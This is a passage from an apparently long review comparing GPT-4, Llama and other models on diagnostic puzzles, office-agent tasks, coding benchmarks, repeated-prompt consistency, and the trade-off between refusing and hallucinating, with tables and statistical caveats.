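*Comparison of Frontier Open-Source and Proprietary Large Language Models for Complex Diagnoses* (Buckley, Crowe and colleagues, 2025), a Harvard-led study, tested Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 on 70 diagnostic puzzles from Massachusetts General Hospital that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published. Each model produced a list of possible diagnoses from a case summary, and two physicians scored the list. Llama's list contained the right diagnosis in 49 cases (70%) and GPT-4's in 45 (64%). Llama's first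 suggestion was right in 29 cases and GPT-4's in 26.

Chance alone would produce a gap of at least four cases about a third of the time (P = .35), so the study doesn't show that Llama was better. It doesn't show that the models were equal either, because the results, treated as two separate samples, are consistent with anything from a 10-point lead for GPT-4 to a 21-point lead for Llama.

Models with similar totals can also get different cases right. The published P value is consistent with Llama alone being right on 11 cases and GPT-4 alone on seven, in which case the models would have differed on about a quarter of the cases. In one case, Llama listed the rare disease Langerhans cell histiocytosis and GPT-4 listed nothing close. In another, GPT-4 listed the correct answer, syphilis, and Llama did not.

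Buckley and colleagues tested only Llama, in August 2024, and reused GPT-4 results from a 2023 study. Reviewers in that study agreed on 66% of their scores before discussing them, compared with 78% in the Llama evaluation, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable. The team also tested Llama on 22 cases published after its training data ended, and its answers included the correct diagnosis in 16 of them (73%). This makes it unlikely that Llama had simply memorized the older cases, but the team did not test GPT-4 on the newer ones.

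The study mainly shows that by the summer of 2024, a hospital could download a model about as good at these puzzles as GPT-4 had been a year earlier. OpenAI had by then released GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which Buckley and colleagues did not test. That difference in versions and the unknown size of Sami's Llama could by themselves explain why the two studies disagree.

*Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) is a much larger comparison that includes Llama 4. It used the records of 1,000 hospital admissions, with an average of 14 diagnoses each. That was too many for physicians to mark by hand, so a second language model judged the answers. For each true diagnosis, it decided whether the diagnosis could be inferred from the record and, if so, whether the tested model had listed it. A model's score, called the hit rate, is the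 share of inferable diagnoses it listed.

With GPT-4.1 as judge, Llama 4 Scout found 93.4% of the diagnoses and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o found 93.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4.1 itself, released in the same month as Scout, found 96.8%, missing about half as many as Scout did. Sarvari and Al-fagih did not test the larger Llama 4 model, Maverick.

The choice of judge affected scores more than the choice of model. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, GPT-4o scored at least 99.3% on the same prompt, so its apparent miss rate fell from 7% to less than 1%. GPT-4 Turbo graded leniently, giving credit for a dangerous heart rhythm because the model being tested had listed heart failure, which can cause one. GPT-4.1 excluded that diagnosis from the count because the record contained no heart tracing.

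There are other reasons to treat the ranking with some caution. GPT-4.1 graded its own answers. The hit rate does not penalize wrong diagnoses, so a model that lists more possibilities has an advantage. Both researchers work for Rhazes AI, a medical AI company, though the study did not test the company's own product.

Sarvari and Al-fagih tested Llama 3.1 405B only in the rounds that GPT-4 Turbo judged, where it scored 98.8%. With the same settings and the same prompt, which included a long worked example, GPT-4 Turbo scored 99.0% and the May 2024 GPT-4o scored 99.4%. The researchers also wrote a prompt with more precise instructions and no worked example, which raised the November 2024 GPT-4o's score from 99.1% to 99.6%. They did not try this prompt on Llama 3.1, so a comparison of Llama 3.1's best score with GPT-4o's would partly reflect the difference in prompts.

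The newest models generally did better with the precise instructions, while several older or smaller ones did better with the worked example. This fits the large gains that Llama 2 13B made from examples in the X-ray study. But the two prompts differed in several ways, so the result can't be attributed to the example alone.

All of these studies gave the models a prepared description of the patient. Separate trials with lay users test whether people can get equally good answers by describing their own symptoms.

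### Office work and coding

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on 175 tasks in an imitation software company with its own websites, files and chat system. In one task, the agent must fill in part of a US tax form from the company's spreadsheets and ask the finance director about two unclear points. Another language model plays the finance director and the other colleagues. A task counts as complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and most of the checks are small programs run on the resulting files and messages.

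GPT-4o completed 15 tasks (8.6%) and Llama 3.1 405B completed 13 (7.4%). The 95% margin on that difference is nearly six points either way, so the two models were indistinguishable. The results by department suggest different strengths, but the counts are tiny:

| Department | Tasks | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 69 | 9 | 4 |
| Project management | 28 | 5 | 6 |
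| Human resources | 29 | 0 | 2 |
| Administration | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Data science | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Finance | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 0 | 1 |

In Meta's published scores, both models solved roughly nine in ten short programming problems, and Llama led on calling software tools. These scores were a poor guide to performance on professional tasks. Both models failed at least 85% of the time on full engineering tasks, and Llama did not lead in a job that consists largely of using tools.

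Some of the failures had little to do with office skills. The agent software read web pages as text and often could not work out how to close a welcome pop-up on the company's document site. Of the 70 tasks that involved this site, GPT-4o completed one and Llama completed none. Another agent program, which read pages as images, handled the pop-up better but got lost more easily on complicated pages.

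Llama averaged 23 steps and $3.20 per task, compared with 15 steps and $1.30 for GPT-4o, a difference in cost that users would have noticed. From reading the logs, Xu and colleagues had the impression that GPT-4o gave up sooner on tasks beyond its ability, which would often save time for users waiting for a result.

Changing the Llama version or the agent program made more difference than choosing between GPT-4o and Llama. Llama 3.1 70B completed three tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, released less than five months later at the same size, completed 12, nearly as many as the 405B model at less than a third of the cost. GPT-4o completed 15 tasks in the first agent program and seven in the second, where it ran alongside another OpenAI model.

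How Llama 4 ranked in coding depended on the test. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, a DeepLearning.AI news item on the April 2025 launch, reports that Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4o across the benchmarks in the announcement. The result was different on Aider Polyglot, a harder test of practical coding. Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* explains that a model has to solve 225 difficult exercises in six programming languages by editing files. If its first attempt at an exercise fails, it gets the automatic test results and one more try.

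Maverick solved 16% of the exercises, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. Wizwand's *Code Editing on Aider-Polyglot*, a collection of published scores, lists the same score for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Maverick led at launch, but here it tied with a model almost a year older, with a sampling error of about seven points either way on the difference.

Epoch AI also lists an OpenAI model, apparently GPT-4.1 mini, that was released eight days after Maverick and solved 32% of the coding exercises, twice as many as Maverick. That gap is far too large to be due to the chance selection of exercises. Yet the two models scored almost the same on graduate-level science questions, with 67% for Maverick and 66% for the OpenAI model. Someone choosing between them by their science scores would not have expected the difference in coding.

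Llama 4 also came out behind in another coding test from the week after its launch. OraCore's *Rootly benchmark* reports that the software company Rootly gave models 100 bug reports from the social network Mastodon's code and asked them to pick the matching fix from four choices. Maverick got 70% right, 18 points below GPT-4o. Llama 4 also did worse than the older Llama 3.3. This is a second-hand account of a company's own test, and recognizing a fix is easier than writing one, so it supports the Aider result only weakly.

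### Llama's open-weight successors

Recent head-to-head studies seldom include Llama, but they do compare closed models with the open-weight models that have replaced it. In early 2026, *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra et al.) tested 11 models on 200 software tasks. Half the tasks involved connecting business systems so that data flowed between them, and the other half involved using system logs and developers' chat messages to find and fix the cause of a failure. The scores are average success rates over three tries.

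| Model | Weights | Connecting systems | Fixing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 49.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | Closed | 40.3% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 41.0% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 11.7% | 20.0% |

Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex on both halves of the test, though Anthropic's Claude was well ahead of both. DeepSeek V3.2 matched GPT-5.2 Codex at fixing failures but trailed it by 29 points at connecting systems, so a buyer who had seen only one half of the results would have badly misjudged the other. The model version mattered a great deal, as it had for Llama. An earlier Kimi model, K2 Instruct, scored only 18.3% and 4.0% on the same tasks.

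In medicine, *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge* (Chan, Xu and Lv, 2025) tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 on 100 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, following the approach of the Llama 3.1 study. It found the two models roughly equal. Like the Llama 3.1 study, however, it compared an open model with an older closed one, and it used published GPT-4 scores instead of running GPT-4 again.

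Newer work suggests that these puzzles cover only part of a doctor's job. In a 2026 study announced by Mass General Brigham, researchers gave 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT and DeepSeek, the details of 29 cases in stages, much as a doctor would learn them. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential, the list of possibilities that guides which tests to order. Buckley and colleagues had warned that their own cases came as "highly informative" summaries. Two models that tie on such summaries may still differ in how well they produce a differential, or both may do it poorly.

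### The gaps side by side

The direct comparisons are consistent with a gap that varied by model generation. GPT-4 led Llama 2, Llama 3.1 405B was close to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Llama 4 was close to GPT-4o but behind the OpenAI models released in the same month. The comparisons are much weaker evidence about how the gap varies by task, because the task and the generation changed together. Report labeling was tested only with Llama 2, the simulated office only with Llama 3, and Aider's code editing only with Llama 4. The gap in labeling might be small because the task was easy, and the gap in code editing might be large because Llama 4 was a weak release.

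| Task | GPT-4 family | Llama family | Sample | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | GPT-4, spring 2023 | Llama 2 70B | 18 cases, chosen by GPT-4's scores | GPT-4 ahead by 2.5 to 2.75 on a 15-point scale |
| X-ray labels, hospital reports | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | 500 reports | GPT-4 ahead by 2.5 points, or 0.8 with examples |
| X-ray labels, public reports | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B | 450 reports | GPT-4 ahead by 0.3 points, or 1.4 with examples |
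| Pediatric radiology questions | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1, size not given | 79 questions | GPT-4 Turbo ahead by 11.4 points |
| Diagnostic puzzles | GPT-4, 2023 results | Llama 3.1 405B | 70 cases | Llama ahead by 5.7 points, not significant |
| Simulated office work | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | 175 tasks | GPT-4o ahead by 1.1 points, within the margin of error |
| Diagnoses from hospital records | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 4 Scout | 1,000 admissions | Llama ahead by 0.4 points, not significant |
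| Diagnoses from hospital records | GPT-4.1 | Llama 4 Scout | 1,000 admissions | GPT-4.1 ahead by 3.4 points |
| Code editing | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 4 Maverick | 225 exercises | None |
| Code editing | Apparently GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick | 225 exercises | GPT-4.1 mini ahead by 16 points |

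## Tests of consistency on repeated, reworded and simple questions

Most of the comparisons so far gave each model one try at each task and counted the right answers. That misses much of what bothers users, such as a wrong answer to an easy question or a good answer that the model can't repeat the next day. Researchers have tested for these failures by asking questions so simple that a dependable model should never miss one, running the same prompt many times, and rewording prompts without changing the task.

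### Simple questions with the bad ones removed

When models reach about 95% on a benchmark, researchers tend to blame the remaining errors on faulty questions and move on to a harder test. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models, then inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and discarded questions that contradicted themselves, left out information or had several defensible answers. One discarded problem from GSM8K, the grade-school math test, starts with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

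The team removed 26 of the 300 GSM8K problems it sampled, and between 16% and 34% of the questions in three reading tests. There may be more bad questions, because the team did not inspect those on which every model agreed with the answer key.

Faulty benchmark questions can hide a model's real failures. If the answer key is wrong on 5 questions out of 100, a flawless model scores 95 and a model that makes two real mistakes scores 93. A reader would probably attribute both models' lost points to noise. Vendrow and colleagues found that bad questions had caused 77% of the models' errors on one set of elementary word problems, but only 48% on GSM8K and 5% on high-school math. The rest were the models' own mistakes. For example, most models failed a question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen until "it" is full of ink, because they interpreted "it" as the pen.

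The overall score is an average error rate across five kinds of text task. Llama 3.1 405B averaged 1.91%, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o 2.40% and the November version 2.48%. The counts behind those averages are more informative:

| Cleaned test | Questions | Llama 3.1 405B errors | GPT-4o (August) errors | GPT-4o (November) errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest arithmetic, three sets | 421 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
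| Elementary word problems (SVAMP) | 273 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 274 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| High-school math (from MMLU) | 268 | 28 | 22 | 20 |
| Logic puzzles, three sets | 591 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Checking claims against tables | 173 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading comprehension, three sets | 557 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 195 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 2,752 | 58 | 65 | 66 |

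The order reverses on high-school math. That set accounts for almost half of Llama's errors but barely affects the average, because it is one of six math sets within one of the five categories. The pronoun test is a category by itself, so a mistake there lowers a model's average about eight times as much as a mistake in high-school math. Two pronoun questions and five questions from one reading test account for most of Llama's lead over the August GPT-4o.

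That lead is half a percentage point, with a margin of error of about one point either way, or roughly 0.7 if the two models tended to miss the same questions. GPT-4o's advantage in high-school math could also be due to chance. So the study gives no good reason to call either model more reliable, and someone who cared mainly about high-school math could weight the sets to put GPT-4o first.

The differences within each family were much larger. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 4.02% errors and GPT-4o mini 6.88%, so a user who switched to a smaller model in the same family to save money would have noticed a bigger difference than a user who switched families.

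Meta's published GSM8K scores correspond to three or four errors per hundred problems for both Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. On the cleaned questions, Llama missed fewer than one in a hundred, and the two GPT-4o versions missed between one and three. The samples and prompts differed, but many of the errors in the published scores probably came from flaws in the benchmark.

Some failures were systematic. When the researchers asked which of two events in a passage happened second, three models from Google and Mistral named the first event more than 85% of the time, while other models handled the same wording well. Asking again would rarely fix such an error. Other errors appear only on some runs, so finding them requires repeating the question.

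### The same prompt, run again

In *Are LLMs reliable?*, Carandang, Araña and colleagues (2025) had twelve models write clinical notes from transcripts of 112 role-played medical appointments. Each model wrote ten notes per transcript from the same prompt, with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely token every time.

They compared the ten notes in all 45 possible pairs and recorded how many pairs matched character for character. They also used BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close two texts are in meaning, to compare the notes with one another and with a note by an expert. A score of 100 means no difference. These are the medians for the Meta and OpenAI models:

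| Model | Identical pairs | Closeness to each other | Closeness to the expert's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100% | 100 | 80.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100 | 83.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 98.4 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80% | 100 | 85.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22% | 96.3 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 97.4 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 97.5 | 87.0 |

A model that wrote nine identical notes and one different one would score 80%, so Llama 3.1 70B came close to writing the same note every time for a typical transcript. GPT-4o usually wrote ten different notes. Meta's models were generally more consistent than OpenAI's, and the smallest Llamas were more consistent than the largest. However, the 405B Llama's notes varied slightly more in meaning than GPT-4o's.

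The smallest Llama wrote the same note every time, and its notes were the furthest from the experts'. If a model this consistent omits a patient's allergy, it will omit it on every run. A user may have a better chance of catching an error that changes between runs, because a different answer on the second run shows that something is wrong.

Carandang and colleagues named Llama 3.1 70B the most reliable model overall, which gives a lot of weight to consistency across repeated runs. GPT-4o's notes scored about a point higher against the experts' notes, and its ten versions differed far more in wording than in content. BERTScore is also an imprecise measure of correctness. All twelve models scored between 80 and 88, and a note that named the wrong knee as the painful one would probably score only slightly lower than a correct one.

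The hosting service may explain part of the difference between the families. The researchers reached the Llama models through Amazon's cloud and the GPT-4o models through OpenAI's API. Small rounding differences in how a service runs a model can change its output even at a temperature of zero. But the hosting service is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since one Claude model on Amazon's cloud gave 100% identical pairs and another gave none.

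Variation in how a chatbot phrases its answers does little harm if every version is right, but a run that produces nothing usable is a failure. In *Beyond accuracy*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve chatbots on a clerical job that an exam office might give them. Each had to read a 60-question endocrinology exam and fill in a table with eight details about every question, such as its chapter and difficulty. The researchers used the ordinary web versions and ran the job three times on each. They left out Llama because they found no web access to it that met their conditions, and the OpenAI model was GPT-5.5. The study therefore doesn't compare GPT-4 with Llama, but it does show that testing a chatbot only once can miss problems.

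GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, two Chinese models, each filled in every row correctly in two runs and delivered nothing in the third. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had one perfect run and two refusals. Judged only on their good runs, these three models would have tied with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was perfect every time. GPT-5.5 failed more consistently. It finished all three runs but got only 25.6% of the rows entirely right, mainly because it shortened or rewrote the description of what each question tested.

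Some of these failures came from the service, not the model. Kimi's system, for example, cut the model off after six minutes, which is closer to an outage than to an unreliable answer, though the user gets no table either way. Three runs are too few to measure how often a model fails. A model that fails a third of the time still has a 30% chance of passing all three.

### Wording and format

People rarely repeat a question in the same words, and a change in phrasing can greatly affect accuracy. In the fruit-counting test described earlier, Ball and colleagues asked GPT-4 to count the mangoes in a list of twenty fruits. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. They collected about 37,000 GPT-4 answers across all their tasks, enough to rule out chance as the cause of a difference that large.

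The same change to a question could help on one task and hurt on another. Attaching a person's name to each number in a list of eleven cut GPT-4's accuracy at sorting the list from 95% to 52%, but raised its accuracy at finding the median from 68% to 90%. GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying a two-digit number by a four-digit one was 69% with the numbers in one order and 80% with them in the other.

Ball and colleagues repeated the counting test on Llama 3 8B. These are the results for lists of ten items:

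| Version of the task | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question first, mangoes and peaches | 89.0% | 37.4% | 51.6 points |
| Question first, two unusual words | 91.2% | 25.2% | 66.0 points |
| Question first, more mangoes than peaches | 70.2% | 31.2% | 39.0 points |
| List first, mangoes and peaches | 96.6% | 23.0% | 73.6 points |

All four versions test the same skill, but GPT-4's lead ranges from 39 to 74 points. Putting the list first raised GPT-4's score and lowered Llama's. A benchmark with one fixed prompt would have shown only one of these gaps.

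The size of the lead is weak evidence about the two families, because Llama 3 8B is a small model and the researchers compressed it to run on their own machine. They also asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning and chose tasks that may be unusually hard for language models. Counting requires attention to every item in the list, while many everyday questions depend on a few key words. Earlier work by Melanie Sclar and others had examined how phrasing affects Llama 2 13B on multiple-choice tasks. Ball's team tested GPT-4 partly to see whether a much larger model would be free of the problem, and found that GPT-4 had it too.

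Format can also lower a score even when the model knows the answer. In *LLMRank*, Agrawal and Gupta (2025) used RouterBench, a dataset of replies and scores from eleven models, to train a router, which sends each question to the model with the best combination of quality and cost. In their table of those scores, the first GPT-4 Turbo preview gets 85.0% on the MMLU exam, and Llama 2 70B gets 2.8%.

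MMLU questions have four options, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%. Lack of knowledge therefore cannot explain Llama 2 70B's score of 2.8% on more than 13,000 questions. In the same table, the model gets 74.1% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Code Llama 34B shows a similar pattern, with 0.5% on MMLU and 37.7% on ARC-Challenge.

Answer parsing, the step in which a program extracts the model's choice from its reply, is the obvious possible explanation. An ARC-Challenge prompt from the dataset includes an instruction to print a single letter without explanation. A chat model may reply with a full sentence anyway, and a program that accepts only a letter would mark that sentence wrong even if it named the right option.

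However, nobody has shown that this happened. Agrawal and Gupta print the scores without comment. Llama 2's result on ARC-Challenge means that the scoring program could read most of its answers there, so something must have differed between the two tests. Services charge by the token, so longer replies cost more. Llama 2 70B cost 13% more than Yi 34B both on MMLU and on the common-sense test HellaSwag, where it scored a plausible 53.9%. This suggests that its MMLU replies were not unusually long, unless the dataset's makers cut every reply off at the same point. Damaged or mislabeled data could also explain the MMLU score. RouterBench stores the replies, so reading a few dozen of them would probably show the cause.

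The table shows an 82-point gap between GPT-4 and Llama 2 on MMLU and a 23-point gap on ARC-Challenge, but only the ARC-Challenge gap is believable. A router trained on the MMLU results would almost never predict that Llama 2 would answer an exam question correctly.

Zhang and colleagues found a clearer case of the same kind of problem in ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. It scored 72.8% on the exam table when they compared its output with the answer key character by character, and 99.4% when they ignored differences such as extra spaces. A person reading the table would hardly have noticed those spaces, but a program that needed an exact match would have rejected more than a quarter of the entries. Whether a format error should count depends on who or what will use the answer.

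### Ten versions of an instruction

IFEval, one of the benchmarks in Meta's 2024 comparison, checks whether a model obeys instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval to test whether a model can follow ten similar prompts, the original and nine variants. A language model wrote the variants for each of the 541 original prompts. Three rephrase the request, three add a harmless extra instruction, and three change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400.

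The researchers' measure, reliable@10, gives credit only if the model satisfies the original prompt and all nine related prompts, whereas pass^k repeats one prompt. They also had each model choose its most likely token at every step, so nearly all the variation comes from differences between the prompts.

| Measure | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 95.9% | 92.1% | 3.8 points |
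| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% | 88.9% | 1.5 points |
| Original and three with an extra instruction | 86.5% | 80.0% | 6.5 points |
| Original and three with a changed detail | 88.7% | 80.6% | 8.1 points |
| All ten | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 points |

A year after its release, Llama 3.3 70B was the most reliable of the 26 open-weight models in the study. GPT-5, a reasoning model, was the most reliable of all 46. The gap between them was smallest when only the wording changed and much larger when the requirements changed, so a user who only rephrases requests would see little difference between the two.

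The fall from 92.1% to 71.0% partly reflects harder instructions, not only inconsistency. "Around 450 words" is stricter than "at least 400", and an extra instruction gives the model more to keep track of. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make a response harder to plan. Still, a person who can follow one version of such an instruction can usually follow the others.

The stricter measure also separated models that looked alike on ordinary accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B was at most 6.5 points behind Llama 3.3 70B on the original prompts but 14 points behind on all ten. Google's Gemma 3 27B ranked seventeenth among the open-weight models on the original prompts but seventh on all ten. The test has an important limit for everyday use: it checks only whether a reply obeys the stated constraints, so a nonsensical blog post about sleep would pass if it were the right length.

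### Humanity's First Exam

The newest models still fail on simple questions. In Humanity's First Exam, published in November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer in about a minute. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The strictest score is the chance that a model, given four tries at each prompt in a family, gets all 16 answers right.

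| Model | One try | Four tries at one prompt, all correct | Sixteen tries in a family, all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

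The five best models score between 96% and 98% on a single try but average 85.8% on the strictest measure, which requires all sixteen answers to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by one point on a single try and by nine points on the strictest measure. Its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 grows from 6.6 points to 29.4.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread at random, it would complete only about 70% of the families without a mistake, the figure obtained by multiplying its single-try scores. It completes 92.4% because its errors are concentrated in a few prompts, which it gets wrong nearly every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right in six tries, and the rest from prompts that it sometimes got right.

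Users would struggle to guess which prompts those are. When one of the twelve best models had any failures in a family of four prompts, they were usually confined to one prompt, and the model answered the other three correctly on all six tries. A model that answered one question correctly could therefore still fail a near copy. Some variants were hard for almost every model. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

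Mistakes in reading images caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are not directly comparable with the text-only tests above. On the families that used only text, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strictest measure. Extra reasoning helped mostly with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbol tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

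Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five leading models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they chose the variants in a similar way. An ordinary user would meet such questions less often and should expect lower failure rates. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the selection probably did not single out those models. All 18 are from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the main results don't show how Llama or its open-weight successors would do.

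People make mistakes on these questions too. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or other aids, and the researchers discarded any question that fewer than three of them solved. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time. The best models scored higher than that on single tries, but the researchers never asked people to answer the same question four times.

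## The kinds of mistakes each family makes

Two models that both score 80% can differ in how they handle questions they can't answer. If one declines to answer and the other gives wrong answers that sound right, most people would much prefer the first.

### Correct, incorrect and avoidant answers

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tracked this difference across generations of models. They tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, from the smallest GPT-3 of 2020 to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They also tested ten of Meta's, from the original LLaMA 7B to the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and twelve from an open research project called BLOOM. Each model worked through five sets of tasks:

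| Task set | Example | What makes a question harder |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Add 24427 and 7120 | More carrying |
| Anagrams | Unscramble "ngiotuq" | More letters |
| Geography | Name the largest city within 27 km of Toronto | A less well-known city |
| Science | Multiple-choice questions, from basic to graduate level | People's own ratings |
| Transformations | List a patient's prescribed drugs in alphabetical order | Longer text and more changes to it |

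The researchers used a survey to put all five sets on one difficulty scale, from 0 to 100, which estimates the percentage of people who would fail a question. They asked every question in 15 phrasings, with the temperature at zero, and used text-matching rules to sort about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, admissions of ignorance and text that did not address the question.

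The researchers looked at how often models avoided a question, how much the phrasing mattered, and whether errors came where people would expect them. They called the last of these difficulty concordance. A model with perfect concordance gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it, so its user can learn where to stop trusting it. They measured the effect of phrasing by prompt stability, the chance that an answer stays in the same category under another phrasing chosen at random. A model that can handle "3913 + 92 =" but fails at "Add 3913 and 92" has low stability.

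Models tuned to follow instructions were right more often than untuned ones and were less affected by phrasing, but their errors matched human ideas of difficulty less well. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but it was not this reliable at any difficulty level on the other question sets. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the easiest level.

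That last result is less bad than it sounds. The easiest level of a set may still be hard. For example, the Toronto question, the easiest of the paper's three geography examples, has a difficulty of 92. Also, seven of the ten LLaMA models were untuned versions, not trained to answer questions.

The balance between avoidant and incorrect answers changed more clearly. Avoidance fell across the GPT line until it had almost disappeared by GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. The same shift was weaker in the LLaMA family. The best evidence that tuning causes this shift comes from Llama 2 and BLOOM, because their developers released matching tuned and untuned versions. The tuned versions avoided far fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Avoidance also did not increase much on harder questions, where it would have been most useful.

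Still, the paper's title is harsher than its results. Much of the early models' avoidance was irrelevant text, which is less helpful than "I don't know" but hard to mistake for an answer. When the tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely to admit ignorance. They also gave correct answers more often, so they became less reliable mainly in that their failures were harder to spot.

Zhou and colleagues tested how well people spot models' mistakes. Participants, mostly non-experts, marked each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or chose "unsure". They often accepted wrong answers as correct, even on questions they could recognize as difficult. The researchers found both few model errors and few missed errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, which are both quick to check.

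The latest models in the study are Llama 2 and the June 2023 GPT-4, and it excludes models that reason at length or use outside tools. Meta's next generation of models did not continue the trend toward less avoidance.

### Fabrication or an admission of ignorance

In *HalluLens* (2025), Bang, Ji and colleagues, most of them at Meta, measured how often models make things up. In one test, they generated 5,000 short factual questions from Wikipedia, a source that nearly all large models have trained on. These are the averages over three rounds, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published rates:

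| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 52.6% | 4.1% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.8% | 20.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.6% | 56.8% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.1% | 52.0% | 17.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 83.1% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o is 21 points more accurate than Llama 3.1 405B, but relying on it can take more time. Suppose someone needs 100 such facts, trusts every answer the model gives, and looks up the rest. Looking up a fact takes five minutes, and repairing the damage from a wrong one takes fifteen. With GPT-4o, this person would need about 670 minutes, 20 for lookups and 650 for repairs. With Llama 3.1 405B, the total would be about 458 minutes, 284 for lookups and 174 for repairs. Looking up all 100 facts without a model would take 500 minutes, which is about 42 more than with Llama and 170 fewer than with GPT-4o.

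The better choice depends on how long a wrong fact takes to repair. If it took less than about eight minutes, GPT-4o would be better, as it would be for a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing. At more than about nineteen minutes, neither model would be worth using without checking its answers.

A newer version can also be more accurate but less safe. Out of every hundred questions, Llama 3.3 70B got ten more right than Llama 3.1 70B, a model of the same size, but it also got 22 more wrong. A user who upgraded for the higher score would have seen more than twice as many false answers.

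Llama 3.1's caution did not make it more truthful in every kind of task. The rows below count different failures, so they are comparable across but not down:

| Task | Failure counted | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions | Wrong answers, out of all questions | 43.3% | 11.6% | 40.1% |
| Questions about invented things | Treating the thing as real | 42.3% | 6.9% | 40.8% |
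| Paragraph-length answers | Claims that Wikipedia did not support | 29.0% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Summaries of news stories | Inconsistency with the story | 1.5% | 3.9% | 4.0% |

Llama 3.1 405B was much better than GPT-4o at recognizing that it had no information about invented things such as animals, medicines and shops (one was a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse). But in longer answers, more of GPT-4o's claims had support, and it made fewer errors when it was given the facts.

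One plausible reason for the reversal is the choice of topics. GPT-4o made more errors on obscure subjects, while Llama 3.1 405B's error rate on the short questions it attempted stayed fairly level. The paragraph test left out the most obscure subjects, which would have favored GPT-4o, the model that knew more and guessed more.

Meta's models also graded the answers. Llama 3.1 70B judged the short ones, and Llama 3.1 405B checked the claims in the long ones. That is a reason for some caution, but the short-answer judge had the correct answer to compare with and was right about 96% of the time. GPT-4o also won the paragraph test, even though a Llama model graded it.

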